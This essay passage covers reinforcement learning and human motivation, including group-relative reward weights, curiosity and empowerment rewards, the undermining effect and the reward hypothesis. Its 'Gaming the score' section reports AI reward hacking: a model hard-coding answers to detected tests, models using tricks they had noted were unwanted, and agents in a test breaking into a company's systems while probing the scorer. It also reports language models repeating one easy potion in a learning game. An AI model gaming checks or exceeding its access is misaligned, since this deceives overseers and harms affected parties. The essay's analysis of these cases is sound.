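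√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = 0.433.

Each attempt then gets a weight, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, with a weight of 0.58. If only one attempt in eight had been correct, its weight would have been 2.65, so rarer successes get more weight. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

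The method cannot directly identify which step made an attempt succeed or fail. A wrong attempt might contain 2,000 tokens and a single mistake, but the sound reasoning before the mistake gets the same −0.58 as the mistake itself. A correct attempt might contain a mistake that the model noticed and fixed, and training reinforces that mistake too.

Comparing attempts partly makes up for this. An opening phrase that appears in all eight attempts gets a total weight of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so its probability hardly changes. A useful step that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one gets a total of about 2.9. Over thousands of problems, useful steps become more likely and the weights on irrelevant ones roughly cancel out, but the model needs many attempts to separate them.

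One can also measure how much the outcome of an attempt could teach. When a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a success carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information and a failure log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits. The average is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

No learning method can get more information than this from the outcome alone. In the earlier pretraining example, the single word "mat" carried 2.3 bits, almost three times as much as the outcome of a 2,000-token attempt. Even when success and failure are equally likely, which makes the outcome most informative, it carries only 1 bit. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy compared this kind of training to sucking supervision through a straw.

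Bits measure how unexpected a signal is, and an unexpected signal may be useless. Many of the bits in ordinary text come from a writer's choice between two equally good words, while one bit is enough to record whether a proof works. Still, a student who gets the same problem wrong usually learns more than that she failed. She can go back over her work, find that she dropped a minus sign in the sixth line, keep everything before it, and check her signs next time.

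A model can also review its work, and models trained in this way often catch their own errors before they answer. But when the attempt ends, the update to the model's weights treats the tokens in which it analysed its error the same as the rest. Developers can instead train a second model to score individual steps, which gives more precise feedback but depends on the second model's judgement.

### Sutton's four-part agent

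Sutton doesn't think an agent could learn everything it needs from reward alone. When Patel asked how a new employee could learn so much about clients and the company from a signal as sparse as reward, Sutton replied that people learn from all the data they receive, and that reward is a small part of it. He described an agent with four components.

Besides a policy and a value function, the agent has perception, which builds its sense of its current situation, and a transition model, which contains the agent's beliefs about what its actions will lead to. Sutton's example was Patel's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton for the interview. Sutton calls reward "a small, crucial part" of what the transition model predicts.

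In Keßler and colleagues' study, the simulated learners that built maps estimated the probability that a move would lead to a certain square. When a learner made the move and reached that square, its estimate rose by a fraction of the difference between its current value and 1. With a fraction of 0.1, for example, an estimate of 0.5 would rise to 0.55. The calculation doesn't use the number of points on the square, so a learner can learn its way around without finding any reward.

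A person who takes a wrong turning and arrives late for a meeting has had one bad outcome, but she has also learned that the road is closed and that there is a bakery on the corner. If she wants bread the next day, she knows where to go. Psychologists have known since Edward Tolman's work that animals learn this way while exploring, without any reward, and use the knowledge later.

Sutton's answer deals with the objection that reward carries too little information for a human learner. It also suggests a gap in how developers train models. For example, a model might write a program, run it and get a long error message. The model can use the message in its next attempt, but developers commonly leave such messages out of the update. Training then adjusts the weights using the final score, without teaching the model to predict what the computer would do. An agent of the kind Sutton describes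 would learn from both the score and the computer's response.

A language model arguably already has a transition model from pretraining, since predicting text about the world requires some knowledge of how the world behaves. Sutton objects that predicting text is not predicting how the world will respond. This is true of the training signal, but the network may still have the knowledge, just as someone who has only read about Edmonton may know which airport to fly to.

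### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers gives models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce.

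An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that an untrained model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, while after training it solves A 95% of the time and B never. With one attempt at each problem, its average score goes from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve A, and its chance of solving B at least once is

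1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4%.

The trained model will solve A and still fail at B. Training has made it more reliable and narrower.

In reply, Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer in *ProRL* (2025), using more than 2,000 steps on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. This suggests that the earlier result depended partly on short training and on familiar kinds of problem.

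Later studies controlled more carefully what the model had learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues first taught a model several invented ways to change a string of letters, then rewarded it for applying two of them in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised and to apply longer sequences. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning produced real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably.

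The later results strongly suggest that reward can do more than sharpen existing abilities. But the new abilities were mostly combinations of old ones, and the model had to succeed occasionally before reward could help. Much human practice has the same limits. A pianist can learn a hard passage by combining movements she already knows, but someone who has never touched a piano won't get far with a sonata if a teacher only tells him whether each attempt was right.

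### Changing what counts as a reward

The rewards so far have been juice, water and correct answers, and the learner did not choose them. People are more flexible, because their goals can change how much an outcome is worth to them. At the start of a game of darts, a player wants to hit the triple 20, which scores the most points. But when she has 40 left, the same throw ruins her turn, because she must finish on exactly zero.

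Molinaro and Collins argue in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023) that people's goals determine which outcomes they treat as rewards when learning. Experimenters can show this by telling participants that one meaningless picture counts as success and another as failure. Participants then learn to make the choices that produce the success picture. That picture has never been paired with food or money, so its value comes from the instruction.

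This flexibility takes effort. In six experiments reported in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), Molinaro and Collins found that people learned less well as the number of possible goals grew, but did better when they could use a simple rule to work out which outcomes counted. Molinaro and Collins think that people first hold the goal in working memory, the small store used to keep a phone number in mind, and with practice reduce it to a rule they can apply automatically.

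Other people's choices can also work like rewards. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation in the context of social reinforcement learning* (2020), Najar and colleagues had people learn which options paid off while sometimes seeing what another player chose. Seeing somebody choose an option seemed to directly raise the learner's own estimate of its value. This explained the results better than the idea that seeing a choice sways the learner's next decision and then fades, or that the learner works out what the other player values. It was the best explanation in both main experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, and in a repeat with 302.

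Keßler and colleagues gave their value-copiers this rule, which is one way a young hunter could learn from his elders before catching anything himself. Najar and colleagues also found that people imitated skilled players but not poor ones, so the size of the bonus must depend on who is being watched.

If all of this counts as reward, people may well learn by maximising it, but that is a much weaker claim. When developers train a model, they decide in advance what to reward. A user can later give the model a new goal in a prompt, and the model may pursue it well, but reaching the goal doesn't change the weights. A darts player who adopts a new goal also learns from reaching it. Whether one could still write a single reward function for her whole life, and whether curiosity belongs in it, are separate questions.

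### Gaming the score

A learner that maximises a score may find ways to raise it that its designer never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that earns a point when its program passes a set of tests might write code that detects those tests and prints the expected answers. The tests can't distinguish this program from an honest one, so in a group of eight attempts it could get the same +1.73 on every token, including those in which the model planned the trick.

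In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Because this happened during a test, it doesn't show which part of the agents' training led to it.

People do similar things. In 2011, investigators in the US state of Georgia reported that 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta had taken part in cheating on school tests, in many cases by correcting pupils' answers afterwards. The schools were under heavy pressure to raise their scores, and changing answers was easier than teaching pupils the material.

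The teachers knew that the scores were supposed to show what the children had learned. Some of their colleagues refused to cheat, or reported the cheating, because they cared about the children or about honesty as well as the score. They did this even though it could only hurt them on the measure their employer used. A model may also have learned from human text that cheating is wrong, and some models have written in their reasoning that a trick is not what the user wanted, then used it anyway. But when a trick passes the checker, the training update makes the model more likely to use it again, whatever the model wrote about it.

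Drugs come closer to tampering with the reward signal. Schultz and colleagues note that cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other neurons, and that rats will press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways, often in preference to food or sex. Most people who understand how cocaine works don't want any, though they should if people simply maximised this signal. A defender of the reward account can answer that someone who has never taken the drug hasn't learned its value, and expects to lose her job or marriage if she takes it. It is harder to explain someone who has taken it, still craves it, and asks a friend to keep her money so that she can't buy more.

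## Can curiosity and the wish for mastery be written as a reward?

People often learn things that bring them no food, money or praise. To get machines to do the same, researchers give them an intrinsic reward, which depends on the learner's own state, such as how badly it predicted the last event, rather than on an outside task. The rest of the reinforcement learning method stays the same.

Some biological evidence supports treating curiosity as a reward. Anticipating new knowledge activates the brain's dopamine circuits much as food does, according to *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026). This does not establish what people seek when they are curious.

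### Four ways to reward curiosity

The simplest idea is to reward the learner for being wrong. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues had an agent predict the result of each action and gave it a reward of

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises what the agent sees next, φ̂(s′) is its prediction of that list, and η scales the reward. With this as its only reward, the agent got through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros, because new parts of the level were harder to predict than familiar ones.

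Information gain rewards the learner for changing its beliefs, which can be measured by the KL divergence between its beliefs after an observation and before it. This differs from rewarding prediction error. If a learner watches a fair coin being tossed, its prediction error never goes away because the next toss is unpredictable, but after a thousand tosses another one barely changes its beliefs about the coin. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approximation, in which N attempts at an action in a given situation provide a total of ln(1 + N) units of information. The first attempt provides ln 2, or about 0.69 units, and the hundredth only about 0.01.

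Learning progress rewards the learner for getting better:

learning progress = earlier error − recent error.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this kind in the early 1990s, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed them for robots that choose their own activities.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, concerns control rather than knowledge. The empowerment of a state s is

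E(s) = max I(S′; A | s),

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, or how many bits the result reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions. In a room with four doors that lead to four different places, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same corridor, it is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and if all four are locked, it is zero.

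These rewards can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a learner can choose among three activities, and its error in each is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pure noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

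If a learner can choose between random noise and an activity it can learn, rewarding it for prediction error will lead it to choose the noise and learn nothing. A reward for learning progress will lead it to choose the learnable activity until its prediction error stops falling, either because it has mastered the activity or because it can't improve any further.

### The noisy television

Researchers call the attraction of pure noise the noisy-television problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error were much slower to learn their way through the maze when the television was there, because they could always get another unpredictable picture by changing the channel.

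Pathak and colleagues had partly guarded against this. They trained the summary φ to contain whatever helps to identify the action the agent has just taken, so that it could leave out things the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But the agent can change the television's channel, and a new picture is good evidence that it has just done so. Training therefore favours including the picture in the summary, along with its noise.

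Information gain avoids the problem in principle, but the version that counts attempts may not. If every new picture counts as a new situation, the count starts from zero each time. Lidayan and colleagues dealt with this by merging situations that differ only in unimportant ways before counting, though somebody still has to decide which differences are unimportant.

Rewarding learning progress works better with noise but can steer the learner away from a task that has changed. Suppose the rules of a familiar game change and the error rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Learning progress is then −0.4, which makes the game less attractive than an activity with zero progress, just when the game has something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose ignoring the sign, so that a change of 0.4 in either direction attracts the learner.

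### Infants and toys behind a screen

If infants wanted the largest prediction errors, they would watch the most surprising events longest. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) tested this with 7- and 8-month-olds. Each animation showed a patterned screen that rose and fell, sometimes revealing a toy. The chance of seeing the toy ranged from 0 to 100% across animations. A statistical model estimated the probability p of each event from what the infant had already seen, and the event's surprise was −log₂ p bits.

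Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event's surprisal was about 1.25 bits, a probability of about 0.42 (2^−1.25).

In this experiment, the chance of looking away rose by only about 5% for each standard-deviation increase in the square of the surprise measure, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, with three boxes on the screen, the increase was 31% to 43%, depending on how the statistical model treated the order of events.

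So these infants were not simply seeking prediction errors. They may have been seeking progress, if events of medium difficulty are usually the ones where a learner is improving. But a habit of ignoring very easy and very hard events would produce the same behaviour, and the experiment didn't measure whether the infants' predictions were improving. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes similar preferences for medium complexity in children and adults, which could also have either explanation.

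### Monsters with unpredictable tastes

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 adults to guess which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters came from four families. In three, a monster's appearance determined its food, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. After 15 compulsory guesses with each family, participants made 250 more with whichever families they liked. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and the rest to choose freely.

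The researchers then modelled how attractive each family was to a participant:

U = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress.

Both measures came from the participant's last 15 guesses with that family, and learning progress was the difference in success between the earlier and later part of those guesses. The weights w₁ and w₂ varied between participants. This formula explained the choices of nearly three-quarters of participants better than either measure alone.

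The published fit scores imply that the formula with both measures gave the family a participant picked an average probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for a model that chose at random. Each person's next-best model already reached about 0.36, so the second measure adds little, though the improvement is statistically clear. One reason may be that 15 guesses are too few to measure progress well. Even somebody who guesses at random will typically see a difference of about a quarter between the two parts.

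Learning progress is more closely related to what people end up knowing. Among participants whose choices mostly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mostly chose whatever they were getting wrong. The second group spent a growing share of their guesses on the random family. The comparison doesn't show that following progress caused the better result, since fast learners have more progress to follow. People told to prepare for a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23% for the others, so people can get stuck on a noisy television too, at least if they think they are supposed to understand it.

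Other experiments also link curiosity to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were learning more from it, and chose the next one partly by how much they expected to learn. Their later study of 102 four-year-olds, *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), found that children also preferred games that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Novelty affected exploration in both studies, so learning progress alone doesn't explain it.

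### The potion game

Learning progress is usually measured as a fall in error. By this measure, someone trying to open a combination lock makes no progress until the lock opens, even though each failed attempt rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that people also track this hidden progress.

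The experiment was a game in which 175 students learned to brew six potions. Each potion needed two or four ingredients in the right order, which gave 12 or 24 possible sequences. In each of 144 rounds, a student picked a potion, tried a sequence and found out whether it worked. Students were not paid for success. They then took a surprise test in which they had to make every potion without feedback.

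For each potion, the researchers calculated the share of possibilities that the student had not yet tried:

L = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences).

After nine different failures with a two-ingredient potion, L = 1 − 9/12 = 0.25, while the success rate is still zero. Once the student has made the potion, L is set to 0. Most students preferred potions they had mostly failed to make but that had few possibilities left to try.

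The researchers compared five formulas for how students chose. A formula that combined the success rate with L best described about 63% of students, and one that replaced L with ordinary learning progress best described 12%. A formula that also took account of whether a potion shared part of its recipe with others best described another 22%. These percentages don't measure how many of a student's choices the best formula could predict.

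The measure also depends on the game having a short list of possibilities. A beginner on the violin can't count the untried ways of holding the bow, and Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general formula. But their result is a good reason to doubt the usual version of learning progress, since people who understand a task can tell they are getting closer before their results improve.

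### Language models brew the same potions

A player who wanted only to succeed could find one recipe and use it for the rest of the game. Eight of the 175 students did roughly this, returning to a few potions they could already make. They did well in the free rounds, getting 67% right, but got only 46% right on the test. Most students tried to learn all six potions, and once they had, some made them in turn as if to practise.

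In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a text version of the game 50 times each and compared them with the same students.

| Player | Correct in free rounds | Correct on surprise test | Chose the same potion as in the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
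| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

GPT-5's median test score was 0.17, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. It had typically found one potion it could make and kept making it. Qwen3 did much the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but usually never found its recipe. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, chose potions differently from people.

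Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choice of goals. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as they did, but its scores were much higher and varied less from run to run.

Molinaro and colleagues call the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 reward hacking. That seems a little strong to me, because the game let players choose any potion they liked, so brewing the same one repeatedly broke no rule. The models lacked the students' apparent wish to learn the other potions.

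The study did not compare models before and after training with rewards, so it can't show whether that training caused this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google also trained with rewards, learned every recipe. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its score in the free rounds to 0.99 but its test score only to 0.32. In a separate trial, GPT-5.4 played on a website like the one the students had used and scored 0.27 and 0.18, often repeating actions that had already failed. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, which may play differently.

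### Control as a motive

The potion game was small enough for a player to learn everything in it. Empowerment may matter more in a game with far more to discover. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle and colleagues studied empowerment using records from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them to create as many as 720 objects. Some objects are dead ends, while others can be used to make many more.

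Players tried combinations that seemed likely to work, but they also favoured those likely to produce objects that they could combine with many others. This second preference disappeared in a version without meaningful names, so players must have been using what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be useful. A formula for empowerment therefore can't predict what a person will do without a good deal of knowledge about the world.

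Lidayan and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. The researchers counted how many achievements each player reached, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe from it and then mining coal. Adults who reached more achievements also had higher empowerment, information gain and entropy (here, how varied a player's situations were). In children, the total number of achievements correlated with empowerment and entropy but not with information gain, perhaps because many of the actions they tried had no effect.

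I'm cautious about treating these correlations as evidence of a motive. A player who has made a pickaxe can do more than one who hasn't, so empowerment will rise with achievement even if the player only wants to see what coal looks like. Brändle and colleagues have better evidence because they looked at which combinations players chose to try.

The researchers also trained reinforcement-learning agents in Crafter, giving each a million steps. Adults took about 2,700 steps on average, yet outperformed the agents rewarded for entropy or information gain on every measure of exploration. The agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children on most measures. Unlike the human players, the agents had to learn from scratch what wood is for. The study had no agent rewarded for empowerment.

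Control over one's surroundings is also a rather narrow idea of mastery. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) imagine a Minecraft player who puts all their effort into a perfect wooden fortress in a forest and then has to move to a desert. A player who has learned how materials and building techniques work can start again there. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring empowerment over the learner's own knowledge, meaning in how many useful and predictable ways the learner can recombine what it knows. This is closer to what people usually mean by mastery, but the proposal is theoretical, and they don't test it on people.

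### Does a prize add to enjoyment?

Engineers often combine the two kinds of reward by adding them:

total reward = outside reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the learner still maximises a single number.

Adding a curiosity reward can work very well. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to obey commands such as "push red cube". The robots were rewarded for obeying, and some also got a curiosity reward for information gain and varied movements. They practised 60 of 180 possible commands. On the other 120, robots with the full curiosity reward succeeded 85% of the time, and robots without it succeeded 41% of the time. The robots without it reached 81% after twice as much training, so curiosity mainly made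 learning faster.

An outside reward can reduce people's later interest in an activity. In the best-known example, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put out the pens again without offering a certificate, and observers recorded how much of the time each child spent drawing.

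| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 8.6% |
| Got a surprise certificate | 18.1% |
| Got no certificate | 16.7% |

The drop, which psychologists call the undermining effect, appeared only in children who had drawn in order to get the certificate. Those who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing, so the certificate itself did no harm.

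Two large reviews disagreed about how generally rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined about a hundred experiments and found no reduction overall. They found harm only when people expected a material reward merely for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that material rewards usually did reduce intrinsic motivation. Rewards given just for taking part lowered how much people later chose to do the task by 0.40 standard deviations, and rewards that depended on doing well lowered it by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 would put an average person in the rewarded group at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group.

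Much of this conflict comes from what the reviewers averaged together. In Deci and colleagues' review, praise raised later interest by about a third of a standard deviation. Averaging praise with prizes that lower interest will therefore produce an overall effect near zero, even if both effects are real. It also matters whether the task was interesting to begin with, since a prize can't reduce interest that people never had. The reviews still disagreed about prizes for good performance, but both found that promising people a prize just for doing something can reduce how much they do it later. That finding is enough to make simply adding rewards together a problem.

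Suppose that drawing is worth 1 to a child and a certificate is worth 2. While she expects certificates, she learns that drawing leads to a total reward of 3. When the certificates stop, the reward goes back to 1. If each session corrects half of the error, her estimate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.5 and 1.25. It approaches 1 but never goes below it. A child who never saw a certificate has an estimate of 1 throughout. Adding the two rewards therefore predicts that the child who had expected certificates will draw at least as much as the child who never saw one. In the experiment, children who had expected certificates drew about half as much as those who never saw one.

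The formula can reproduce the effect only if β changes. Lepper and colleagues thought that children work out what they like partly from what they have done. A child who has been drawing without a reward can conclude that she enjoys it, while one who drew for a certificate may conclude that the certificate was her reason. β could be written to fall whenever an outside reward is enough to explain the behaviour. The formula would then fit, but how much she enjoys drawing would depend on why she thinks she drew last time, as well as on the drawing itself.

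### Competence and autonomy

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory explains the effect by people's needs to feel competent, to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy), and to feel connected to others. Praise can make someone feel competent, but a promised prize can make her feel that somebody else is directing her, and she then enjoys the activity less.

Competence looks fairly easy to write as a reward, since learning progress and success at a chosen goal both capture part of it. Autonomy is harder, because empowerment, perhaps the most obvious candidate, measures how much a person can do, not whether she is doing it for her own reasons. A decorator with every tool she could want has plenty of control over the wall, even if her client dictates each brushstroke. If she resents the job, it is because of the client, whom the formula for empowerment leaves out.

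According to the theory, outside goals are not always harmful. In Ten and colleagues' experiment, 88 of the 196 people told to prepare for a test mastered all three learnable families of monsters, compared with 52 of the 186 who were not told this. Ten and colleagues suggest that the instruction helped because it set a general aim and left people free to choose how to pursue it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure whether people still wanted to play with the monsters after the test was over, so it didn't test the undermining effect.

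### Goals that nobody needs

A child walking home decides not to step on any cracks in the pavement. This slows her down and leaves her fewer places to put her feet, so her choice is hard to explain as a search for empowerment. She may get a little better at it, but she has probably known for years where her feet will land, and tomorrow she may decide to touch every lamp post instead.

In *In praise of folly* (2024), Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz argue that people often pursue goals that have no obvious use and don't even seem to provide information. They think the benefit lies in the thinking such goals require. Somebody who wants to build a tower of biscuits has a definite problem to solve, and can judge each idea by whether it would help. Her plans may turn out to be useful for something else, and other people can copy them without sharing her goal.

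Lidayan and colleagues found that children who stated goals aloud more often while playing Crafter also explored it more successfully. This fits this account, though the better players may have had more goals to talk about.

People can also become attached to an arbitrary goal. In a game by Holton and colleagues that Molinaro and colleagues gave to language models, players fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and lose what they have collected if they switch to another animal. People who start with crabs keep collecting them well after switching would be the better choice. They had no reason to prefer crabs before the round began, so choosing crabs seems to have made them value crabs more.

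Once a goal is fixed, it is easy to write as a reward. The child gets 1 if she reaches the corner without touching a crack and 0 if she doesn't, and reinforcement learning could teach a robot to do the same. It is harder to explain why she chose that goal. The potion players picked from six potions on a screen, so a formula for their choices only had to rank those six. The child has no such list, so a formula for her choice would have to cover goals that nobody has thought of yet.

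A defender of intrinsic reward could add a term that rewards inventing goals, perhaps with a bonus for new ones. Evolution might well have given people something like it, if made-up problems lead to useful ideas often enough. But the term would have to predict which goals children invent and when they get bored with them. If it rewards whatever the child is trying to do, no behaviour could count against it.

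## Does human motivation reduce to one coherent reward function?

When the child reaches the corner without stepping on a crack, an observer can easily write a reward function that she has just maximised. But her brain need not have computed that function, and she need not have been trying to score well on it, just as a ball rolling downhill minimises its height without computing it.

People who say that human motivation reduces to a reward function may mean that some function fits a person's behaviour, that her brain computes one and learns from it, or that she aims to maximise it. Each claim needs different evidence.

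### A reward that fits anything

Some reward function fits any behaviour. Suppose Anna makes coffee at six, resigns from her job by email and goes back to bed. She has maximised a reward function that gives 1 for each thing she did at the moment she did it, and 0 for anything else. If she had gone to work instead, another function of the same kind would have fitted just as well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, studying how to infer a reward from behaviour, pointed out in 2000 that a reward of 0 for everything fits too, because then no behaviour scores higher than any other.

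The claim that some reward function fits a person's behaviour is nearly uninformative. A blog post, *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, compares it to saying that a storm minimises a hidden function.

The claim is more informative if the function must predict behaviour. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes a test in which researchers estimate people's reward from their behaviour, train an artificial agent on that reward, and compare the agent's behaviour with the people's. A function that only lists what Anna did on Monday predicts nothing about Tuesday. If the function instead assigns reward to sleep and a penalty to contact with her manager, its predictions for Tuesday could be wrong, so correct ones would be informative.

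### What a goal must be like

Sutton's reward hypothesis concerns goals rather than past behaviour. It states that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward (a single number). *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. It describes a goal as preferences between histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what a learner observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another.

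They proved that a reward based only on the latest step can express a goal exactly when the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on whether justice or mercy is better |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
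| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for a banana or chocolate to one for an apple or chocolate |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Wanting more money, but refusing any risk to a child's life for it, however small |
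| Time | A first step can weaken a preference about what comes next, by a fixed factor, but can't reverse it | Wanting soup today only if yesterday's lunch wasn't soup |

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to leave them unranked. Suppose a woman can't choose between a career as a violinist and one as a lawyer. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year from the law firm would make her choose law. If she still can't choose, she has no ranking of the two careers, and giving each a single number can't represent that.

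John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four conditions into economics in the 1940s. When preferences meet all four, one can give each history a number u, its utility, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that it causes:

r = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step).

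These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Anyone who meets the first four conditions therefore has a reward function, but the reward for today's lunch may depend on every lunch she has ever eaten. The condition on time removes this dependence. It requires that

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest),

where γ(step) is a number from 0 to 1. The first step adds its own reward and may discount everything after it, but it can't change which continuation is better.

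### Choosing differently in two rooms

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple goals that no step-by-step reward can express. In a version of one, a visitor walks through two rooms and picks a or b in each. She wants her two choices to differ, so she likes a-then-b and b-then-a equally and prefers both to a-then-a or b-then-b.

Let r₁ be the reward for a choice in room one and r₂ the reward for a choice in room two. For a-then-b to beat a-then-a,

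r₁(a) + r₂(b) > r₁(a) + r₂(a), so r₂(b) > r₂(a).

For b-then-a to beat b-then-b,

r₁(b) + r₂(a) > r₁(b) + r₂(b), so r₂(a) > r₂(b).

In the second room, the reward for b would have to be both higher and lower than the reward for a, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't help because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor. The goal breaks the condition on time because her choice in the first room reverses which option she prefers in the second.

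Letting the reward depend on the whole history fixes this. The reward in room two is then 1 if the visitor's choice differs from her choice in room one, and 0 if it doesn't. But she has to remember what she did, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. With twenty rooms, a step-by-step reward needs 40 numbers, one for each of the two choices in each room, while a reward for each complete history needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A learner trying to learn such a reward from experience will hardly ever see the same history twice.

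The goal itself often needs much less memory than this, depending on how much of the past it refers to. If the visitor only wants each choice to differ from the last, she needs to remember only the previous room. An ordinary step-by-step reward works again once "picked a last time" counts as part of her current situation.

To check whether such failures were rare, Abel and colleagues generated random goals in small simulated worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a step-by-step reward could express some of the goals but not all. It failed more often when a goal allowed very different ways of behaving. The two-room case is clearly not a rare exception, but we can't infer much about people from the share of failures, because the goals were random rather than human.

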